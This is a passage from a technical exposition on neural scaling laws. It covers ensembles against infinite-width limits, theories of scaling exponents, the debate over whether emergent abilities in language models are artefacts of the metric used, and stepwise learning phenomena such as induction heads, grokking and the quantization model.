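Kim and colleagues' next finding is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They trained several models of the same size instead of enlarging one, gave each different starting weights and a different data order, and averaged the scores the models gave to each possible next word. An average of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated floor for a single model of any size.

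| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Single model, standard weight decay, best size | 3.75 |
| Single model with 300 million parameters, tuned | 3.57 |
| Single model, tuned, infinite size (estimate) | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models (estimate) | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for averaging (estimate) | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models of infinite size (estimate) | 3.17 |

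The gains are useful in practice. The team also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An average of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 per cent across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion.

In the earlier width experiments, which mostly used fresh data, averaging narrow networks fell well short of one wide network. To explain why averaging works so much better here, Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. A network can often get the right answer from any one of several clues, as when either the wheels or the headlights identify a car. A single network tends to learn one clue and neglect the rest, while separately trained networks pick up different ones. The best settings for averaging fit this theory. They used more passes over the data and less weight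 decay, so each model fitted its data more closely than is best for a model used alone.

If a single infinite network also neglects clues, then several finite networks have something it lacks, but not because they are finite. The estimated loss of an average over infinitely many networks fell as the networks grew, from above 3.43 with 150 million parameters each to 3.17 at infinite size. The ideal system in this case is an infinite collection of infinite networks, which a real ensemble approximates.

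A single network can also gain most of the benefit. The team had eight averaged models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model kept 83 per cent of the improvement, with a loss of 3.36. This training method therefore brought a small network below 3.43, the supposed best score of an infinite one. Even when the text came from one model of the same size, the new model roughly matched that floor. Nobody has yet shown that an infinitely large network trained in this way would reach 3.17, but the 3.36 result makes it hard to argue that only a collection of finite networks can get below 3.43.

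The floor is also uncertain because it comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to only four model sizes. Repeating the runs with different random seeds moved it by at most 0.02, but that does not test whether the curve has the right shape. The models also did not approach a clean continuous limit, since depth fell from 24 layers to 16 as width doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 between the models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The team did not use μP, because another rule for the starting weights had worked better in their software. The floor of 3.43 is therefore an estimate for one way of enlarging a model, and a better way might have a lower floor.

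The advantage also seems to depend on scarce data. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text. The estimated losses for standard training, tuned single models and ensembles were between 1.89 and 1.96, close enough that all three might end at the same value. Averaging appears to reduce the data needed by a factor of about five compared with standard training, rather than allow predictions that a single model could never make.

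### How far the evidence goes against the hypothesis

None of these results meets the test that Simon and colleagues set, because none shows a benefit that is both general and impossible to obtain otherwise. Large steps, noise and ensembles can all improve a network, so being finite, or being one of several finite networks, is not always a handicap. But the benefit of noise is not general, because it vanished with fresh data. Weight decay removed the advantage of smaller models, and retraining on generated text gave a single network most of the ensemble's advantage. The argument against large steps is the least complete, because the central flow has not yet been extended to the noisy training with momentum that laboratories use for large models.

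The replies weaken the bolder idea that making everything infinite gives the best network. Plain gradient flow is not the right limit for training at the edge of stability, and an infinite model with standard weight decay would probably do poorly when data is scarce. Each time, the defender has had to add something to the ideal system. The central flow even keeps the step size η as a setting, because it limits sharpness to 2/η. If large steps improve a network by keeping it in flatter regions, then the best continuous system has a well-chosen limit on sharpness, and shrinking the steps to zero without adding that limit would make the network worse.

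## How a smoothly shrinking error can look like a sudden new ability

If enlarging a network mainly shrinks an approximation error, a theory should be able to predict how fast the error falls. One account of scaling laws does this by treating a network as a set of small pieces that together cover the data. It predicts a steady decline, yet researchers have reported that language models gained some abilities all at once. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers scored those abilities.

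### Dividing the data into smaller pieces

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. Photographs of a face may have a million pixels each, but if they differ only in the angle of the head, its tilt and the brightness of the light, three numbers are enough to identify each one. The number of independent ways in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d, which is three here.

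Imagine the pictures as points in a d-dimensional space. At each point the right answer has some value, and these values form a surface that the network has to match. Suppose that a network with N parameters can divide the space into about N equal pieces and fit a flat patch to each. If the pieces have width s, it takes about s^(−d) of them to fill a space of width 1, so

s ≈ N^(−1/d).

A flat patch misses a smooth surface by an amount proportional to s². (On the curve y = x², for instance, a straight line between two points whose x values differ by s misses by at most s²/4.) Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the miss, so it is proportional to s⁴, and the scaling law becomes

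L(N) − L∞ ≈ A × N^(−4/d).

Doubling the number of pieces cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 in one dimension, but by less than 7 per cent in 40 dimensions, where halving the width of every piece would take about a trillion times as many parameters. Bahri and colleagues proved only that the loss shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/d) if neither the target nor the network's output changes too steeply, but they expect an exponent of 4/d or more in practice.

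The same argument applies to data, since more examples leave smaller gaps between them. The team tested this with "student" networks that learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, which let them choose d. As the training set grew, the students' loss fell with an exponent close to 4/d. On standard image collections, the team found the relationship "less clear". Merging the image categories into broader ones didn't change the exponents, but adding noise to the images changed them strongly, as expected if the exponent depended on the shape of the inputs.

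A different law applies once a network is so wide that its remaining error comes mostly from its random starting weights. The gap between it and the infinite network then shrinks like one over the width, whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues call such networks variance-limited, and they use "resolution-limited" for networks whose pieces are too coarse. Averaging many networks cannot make the pieces finer, which would explain why averaging helped Vyas and colleagues' narrow networks so little. The loss gap in Ghosh and colleagues' language models also shrank more slowly than one over the width. Both results suggest that networks of those sizes were resolution-limited, the regime that Simon's mesh describes. By contrast, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a family of chemistry models whose loss fell with an exponent of about 1 in model size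 and 0.54 in data, and concludes that these models were variance-limited in size and short of data.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) compare the formula with numerical simulation in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. An ordinary grid covers a whole space evenly, so in many dimensions its error falls very slowly as cells are added. A network is more like an adaptive grid, which puts cells only where they are needed, so the relevant dimension is that of the data, not the thousands of numbers that represent each word. They also point out that the 4/d rule assumes a smooth surface. For a rough one they suggest 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth signal and about ⅓ for the velocity in a turbulent flow. If human text is rough in this sense, refinement would reduce the error even more slowly.

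The theory's weak point is that nobody has established the value of d for text. Succi and colleagues take it to be about 100. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) infers a value of about 5.7 from a published scaling law, using 2/d in place of 4/d. The theory can't predict the exponent if d is inferred from it, so d has to be measured independently. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) avoids this problem by relating the exponent for data to two statistical properties of language.

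### Abilities that seemed to arrive at a certain size

None of these accounts predicts a jump. However, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases that looked like one. They used "emergent" in its mildest sense, to mean abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In these cases, the score stays close to random guessing until models reach some critical size, then climbs well above that level.

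GPT-3 models scored almost nothing on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, later passed the test with 540 billion.

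These sizes are now out of date. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA soon outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more text, with better filtering. Wei and colleagues had warned that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, just as the grid resolution needed to simulate turbulence depends on the numerical scheme.

They had also noticed that scoring might partly explain the jumps. A test that accepts only a perfect answer may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", they wrote. They checked six tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved. But they thought this was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, where a model only has to choose an option.

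### How errors compound over many steps

Consider a long calculation in which every step must be right. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, its chance of completing k steps without a mistake is

(1 − e)^k, which is close to exp(−k × e) when e is small.

Suppose the error follows a power law with an exponent of ½, so every tenfold increase in size divides it by about 3.2. A 100-step task then gives the following results.

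| Relative size of model | Error per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.32 | 73% |

The average number of wrong steps falls by the same factor each time, while the chance of a perfect run rises from about 1 in 38,000 to nearly 3 in 4. On a test of 1,000 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. Someone who saw only that score would have no reason to expect a model a hundred times larger to complete a third of the tasks.

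A model is more likely than not to complete a task once k × e drops below about 0.7. A task ten times longer therefore requires an error ten times smaller, which with an exponent of ½ means a model a hundred times larger. Each task length has its own threshold in model size, even though the error shrinks smoothly as the model grows.

The formula also limits how steep a rise compounding can explain. Success rises from 10 to 90 per cent as k × e falls about 22-fold, whatever the number of steps. That takes a model about 480 times larger if the exponent is ½, about 10,000 times larger if it is ⅓, and about 25 trillion times larger if it is 0.1. So on a graph where each mark along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in size, a longer task moves the rise to the right without making it steeper.

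Compounding therefore produces a striking jump only when the error on the task falls fairly fast. The average loss of language models falls more slowly, with typical exponents that Succi and colleagues put at 0.05 to 0.10, or about one third in a fit that allows for an irreducible loss. If an arithmetic score jumps as a model becomes 10 to 100 times larger, the error per digit must be falling faster than the average loss, and the formula doesn't explain why.

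### The argument that the jumps came from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that effects like compounding account for the reported jumps. In their view, emergent abilities seemed remarkable because they appeared suddenly and at model sizes nobody could foresee. They traced both features to the researcher's choice of metric. They also attributed the jumps to having too few test questions to detect a small model's rare successes and too few large models to trace the shape of the rise.

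They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. Performance improved steadily with size when they instead scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer.

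They also generated many more test problems, which revealed that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the compounding formula predicts. But the experiment covered only four models, none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether improvement within that range was gradual.

Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed published results for BIG-bench. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a list of claimed cases that Jason Wei had marked by hand, more than 92 per cent used one of two metrics: exact string match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, or multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the model ranks the right option highest and nothing otherwise. How much this figure shows about the cause of the jumps depends on how common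 those metrics are. If most tasks used one of them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

The team checked this more directly with LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

Multiple-choice grade distorts performance differently from compounding. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49 per cent scores zero, and a model that gives it 51 per cent scores one. But a test averages over many questions, and if models pass 50 per cent on different questions at different sizes, the average score still rises gradually. It rises steeply only if models are near 50 per cent on many questions at the same size, as they might be when a model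 is barely better than guessing on all of them.

Nobody had reported abrupt abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks appeared, at certain cutoffs, to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but when the team gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right, the curve looked like a published example of emergence.

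These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump where nothing abrupt has happened, but not that it created every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some earlier claims appear to be mirages and that large models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when speaking to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

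### Tasks that do require every step to be right

In the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but disagreed about what it means. His example is an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring height gives a smooth curve, but clearing the hurdle is still all-or-nothing.

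Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially those that involve reasoning. One wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything after it, and one wrong load can make a bridge design useless. On this view, the strict score is the one that matters, and edit distance is artificial because it gives credit for sums nobody could use. Barak adds that before anyone has solved a complex task, researchers may not know how to break it into simple steps whose error rates they could track. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, they might then be unable to predict which new tasks it will solve.

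This is a good objection to the word "mirage", but it isn't evidence of a discontinuity, since Barak's athlete and the model in the table both improve continuously. It does show that a useful ability can appear over a fairly narrow range of model sizes even if scale only reduces an error.

Requiring consistency still lowers the scores of today's best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

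The gap was far wider for weaker models. Twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved 98.5 to 100 per cent of the families when the scoring allowed for repeated attempts, and 18.6 to 92.4 per cent under the consistent scoring. Whether some of these models appear to have the ability therefore depends on which scoring is used. The benchmark probably understates how consistent models are on ordinary easy questions, because its designers kept only seed questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once.

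An error rate of 3 per cent per try is close to the second row of the table. A model that made independent mistakes at that rate would finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time. But real mistakes are not independent. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model should do much better on a long text-only task than its average error rate suggests.

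The formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error of 3.2 per cent per step becomes 0.32 per cent, and the chance of completing the 100-step task rises from 4 per cent to 73 per cent. Better training could teach a model to do this without making it any larger, and its score would jump just as sharply.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

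*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) disputes Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves, which Barak's reply did not challenge. The team trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with sizes from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and widely varying amounts of training. They then plotted scores on 12 tests against each model's training loss instead of its size.

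Models of different sizes fell on the same curves, so a small model scored about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss with less training. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss reached about 2.2, which means giving the actual next token a probability of about 11 per cent on a geometric average. Below that loss, scores began to climb.

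To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always answers A with full confidence is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which halves the error without any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 therefore shows some ability to identify the right answer, and none of their models beat 0.75 until the loss reached the tipping point.

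Du and colleagues also apply this argument to the LaMDA results. If the published Brier scores were averaged over the answer options, as they suspect, then only the largest model beat guessing on the four BIG-bench tasks. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect models learning to spread probability across the options. This is a serious point because it means a continuous metric can hide the arrival of an ability, just as a strict metric can exaggerate it.

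Their own evidence has gaps. They applied continuous metrics only to the exams, so compounding might still explain the results on the word problems, which take several steps and give no credit for a nearly right answer. The exam scores also bend rather than leap, climbing gradually after the tipping point. Given the noise in the scores, a smooth curve that starts out extremely flat could look much the same. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't allow for even a bend under continuous scoring.

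If models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters begin to pass the exam at the same loss, as the shared curves suggest, the ability depends on how closely a model predicts text and not on a minimum number of units. This fits the approximation view well, because size, data and training time would be three ways to make the same approximation closer. Du and colleagues tested this with only one kind of design and one body of text, and they caution that losses from different training texts are not comparable.

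Researchers see a more abrupt change when they follow a single skill through training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of small public models with copies saved throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten differently initialised models of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model assigned to the right number, a continuous metric, stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

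The jump happened at a different time in each run. It came earlier on average in larger models and never happened in some of the smaller ones. All ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. The team also found a cause in the attention patterns of 16 heads. When they took these patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it, the copy recovered most of the missing performance.

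No choice of scoring explains a result like that, but the jump happens during training and doesn't imply a jump with scale. If larger models are more likely to have learned the skill by the end of training, the share of runs that succeed could rise gradually with model size, even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size would see an abrupt change, and would see it at a different size if it repeated the experiment.

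*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, similarly holds that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden new abilities, while others still appear under continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

### What the choice of metric leaves undecided

Judging whether a model can do a job requires the strict score, but studies cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that a continuous score usually works better for forecasting a larger model's performance. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether scale is refining an approximation, because a smooth curve could come from everything improving gradually or from a model learning many separate skills, each of them abruptly.

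For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers run several checks before calling an ability emergent. They should replace strict scores with continuous ones where they can, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the wording of the prompt, and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. GPT-3's arithmetic fails the first check, while the repetition skill in Pythia passes it and has a known mechanism.

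The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the debate about metrics and loss thresholds misses the point. For Havlík, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single units, much as the weather is hard to derive from the motion of air molecules. This is close to Anderson's sense of the word and may well be right. But it applies equally to a small network that recognises cats, so it doesn't explain what changes when a network grows.

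The simulated pipe shows the limits of the metric argument. Its artificial viscosity fell smoothly as the grid got finer, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss the turbulence as an artefact of looking for eddies. Likewise, a smoothly falling error shows that an ability can appear suddenly without a sudden cause, but it doesn't make the ability an illusion.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, the training loss may be analogous to viscosity, since it falls smoothly while the exam scores stay flat and then start to rise. Physicists know why turbulence sets in where it does, but nobody has given a comparable reason why exam scores should start to rise at a loss of 2.2, so the bend in the scores remains only a possible break.

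## How abrupt steps in learning add up to a smooth curve

The bend in the exam scores that Du and colleagues reported is harder to interpret because no one knows what the models were learning while their loss fell. A network may learn a huge number of separate skills, each fairly suddenly, and these steps may average out to a smooth loss curve. Such steps can be compatible with the approximation view, even though a skill that a network either has or lacks doesn't sound like something it could approximate more closely. They would contradict that view only if they disappeared in an infinite network, and in several cases that theorists can solve, they remain.

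### Why a network can wait a long time and then learn quickly

The simplest network that learns in steps has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function. Because the network is linear, its second layer of weights doesn't let it compute anything a single layer couldn't. The second layer does change how the network learns, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

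Their analysis splits a task into independent components, each with a strength s. If the task is to list the features of living things, the difference between plants and animals affects many features and is a strong component, while the difference between two kinds of finch is a weak one. Let a and b be the weights that carry one component through the first and second layers. The network's version of the component is u = ab, and learning is complete when u equals s. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent becomes

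da/dt = b × (s − ab) and db/dt = a × (s − ab).

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. Both start close to zero, so for a long time neither moves much, but as they grow they speed each other up. If they start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u × (s − u),

and the solution is an S-shaped curve. From a tiny starting value u₀, the network gets halfway to s in a time of about ln(s/u₀) / (2s), and u rises from 10 to 90 per cent of s in a time of about 2.2/s. With u₀ at one millionth, this gives the following times.

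| Strength of the component | Time to get halfway | Time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 22.0 |

The network therefore learns the strongest components first. The delay before each component improves arises because the weights of the two layers multiply. In a comparable single-layer network, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and every component would start improving immediately.

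Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. If u₀ is a millionth of a millionth, the wait for the strongest component doubles to 13.8, while the rise still takes 2.2. On a graph of the whole training run, the curve looks increasingly like a vertical step as the starting weights shrink. If the weights start at exactly zero, they never change and the network learns nothing, so this is a singular limit in Batterman's sense.

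A network with N hidden units can hold at most N components, and Saxe and colleagues explain that training is stable only once the network holds the N strongest. The trained network is then the closest approximation to the full task that its width allows. Adding a unit adds one whole component that the narrower network lacked, so in this case gaining a new ability is the same thing as approximating the task more closely.

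Real networks are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear network, which followed the predicted curves reasonably well, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues list factors that strengthen the tendency to learn components one at a time, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches.

### A step large enough to see in the loss

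Most steps in a language model's learning would not show up in its total loss. One exception is the formation of induction heads, which complete repeated text by copying what came next the last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model that uses the preceding text well should predict the later token much better.

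In models with two or more layers, this advantage stayed below 0.15 nats, the natural unit of loss, for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it hardly changed after that. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, along with a small bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, never gained much of an advantage.

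The changes in individual predictions look like copying from earlier in the text. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears there several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice and they predicted "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. They altered the design so that each attention head could match on the previous token as well as the current one, which removes the need for the first of the two layers. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier than before. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the advantage disappeared. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, and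 the timing of the changes is known from only about 15 saved copies of each model.

Two further studies examined the process in very small transformers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed. The first layer's direct connection to the output had helped earlier in training, but by the end, cutting it lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so the network had replaced a cruder method with a better one. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional space throughout training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's appearance. The wait before it appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

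As in the linear network, a few quantities changing smoothly can produce a sudden gain. But this gain comes with training time and is weak evidence about the effect of scale. In models with at least two layers, size made little difference to when the heads formed or how much they helped.

### Arithmetic that a network masters long after memorising it

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a much longer wait in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on half of all possible divisions modulo 97, with each number given as a meaningless symbol. It was nearly perfect on those examples within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They called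 this delayed generalisation "grokking".

From the outside, it looks as if the network suddenly discovers the rule. To find out what happens inside, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotation. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c was roughly a weighted sum of

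cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term is at its maximum of 1 when c is right. A single term would leave near-ties, since with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. But with k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so together the five terms single out the right one. When the team deleted every other frequency from the network's output, its loss fell by 70 per cent. Deleting any one of the five raised it sharply.

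Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training, and they found that it was in place well before the jump in performance. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400 it still did badly on new sums, but its training answers depended more and more on the five frequencies, and a version of the network restricted to those frequencies kept improving. The loss on new sums dropped suddenly only after that, while weight decay removed the memorised answers.

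Weight decay was necessary in these experiments, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation for this. A memorising circuit competes with a general one that gets the same results with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours the general circuit. The explanation also correctly predicted an effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on much less data.

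Hidden progress of this kind is easy to measure only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

The delay between learning old sums and new ones comes from having too few examples, but the sharp drop in loss does not. When the team supplied enough data, the gap between old and new sums disappeared, but the loss on both still dropped sharply after a wait. The delay also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models that includes one kind of infinitely wide network.

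### From a list of skills to a power law

Induction heads and modular addition are single skills, and a language model would need an enormous number of such skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how the model's total loss could fall along a smooth power law even if it learned each skill abruptly. They call each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum and make three assumptions. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Networks learn quanta in order of usefulness, so a larger network gets further down the same list. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

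Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. After a network has learned the first n quanta, the reducible loss that remains is

(b − a) × the sum of the shares of all quanta after the n-th.

For large n, the sum of k^−(α+1) from k = n onwards is approximately n^−α / α. The remaining loss therefore follows a power law, proportional to n^−α, even though the model learns each quantum in a single jump.

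The exponent makes a large difference. The second column below uses α = 1, and the third uses 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues later measured for language models.

| Quanta learned | Loss remaining, α = 1 | Loss remaining, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

The steps soon become too small to see. The k-th quantum removes a fraction of about α/k of the remaining loss, so the thousandth removes about 0.1% when α is 1 and less than 0.01% when α is 0.083. With the smaller exponent, halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many quanta, so the list has no practical end and text would have no equivalent of a fluid's smallest eddy.

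To get a scaling law in model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the loss falls as N^−α. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum. The number of examples of the k-th quantum in a dataset of D examples is proportional to D × k^−(α+1), so the network can learn roughly D^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), which is a smaller exponent than the one for model size. If α is 1, the exponents are 1 for model size and ½ for data. The chemistry models in the previous section had nearly these exponents, but the paper on those models explains the exponents differently, so matching exponents are weak evidence for any one mechanism.

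The model may also explain why some test scores jump and others climb. A score should rise gradually as networks grow if the test depends on quanta scattered along the list, and sharply if it depends on one quantum or on several close together.

### The parity experiments

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a task whose skills they had designed. Each input was a string of 100 random bits with a label naming one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had three secret positions, and the task was to say whether the bits there added up to an odd number. Knowing only two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. The k-th subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4.

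The team trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and separately varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat until the network or dataset reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, though the order was less regular when the team varied width than when it varied data.

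This shows that the mechanism can work, but not why gradient descent should learn skills one at a time. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) explain why in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model has the skills built in and gives each one a pair of weights that multiply together, so every skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a component in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. The speed of learning is proportional to how often the skill appears, so the k-th skill takes k^(α+1) times as long as the first. When α is 0.6, the second skill takes 3 times as long and the fifth takes 13 times.

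A real network has to discover the skills, so Nam and colleagues added one constant to the model and fitted it to a network learning a single skill. The model then predicted when a network with 1,000 hidden units would learn each of five skills as training went on. It made similar predictions for larger datasets and wider networks, and its predictions for training time also held for a transformer. Five skills is a small test, but correctly predicting later steps from the first is better evidence than fitting a curve after the fact.

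Under the same formulas, if each skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, it rises from 10 to 90 per cent of that strength in about a third of the time it takes to reach 50 per cent. With α = 0.6, the first few skills are learned far enough apart to appear as separate drops in the loss. From about the sixth onwards, each skill begins its rise before the previous one has finished, so the loss curve looks smooth.

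### What the evidence from language models shows

Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues looked for indirect signs of them. They measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert words to and from numbers. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit, and they left it out.

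On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it did on the parity subtasks, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once, just as a person's height depends on many genes. This could well be true, but it makes the model hard to refute, because researchers can attribute a sharp curve to one quantum and a gradual curve to many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that noise could have produced some of the sharp drops.

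They also tried to find the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they worked out which weights each prediction depended on, then grouped the tokens whose predictions depended on similar weights. Many of the groups made sense, such as one where the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. Under the theory, the size of the k-th largest group should fall as k^−1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

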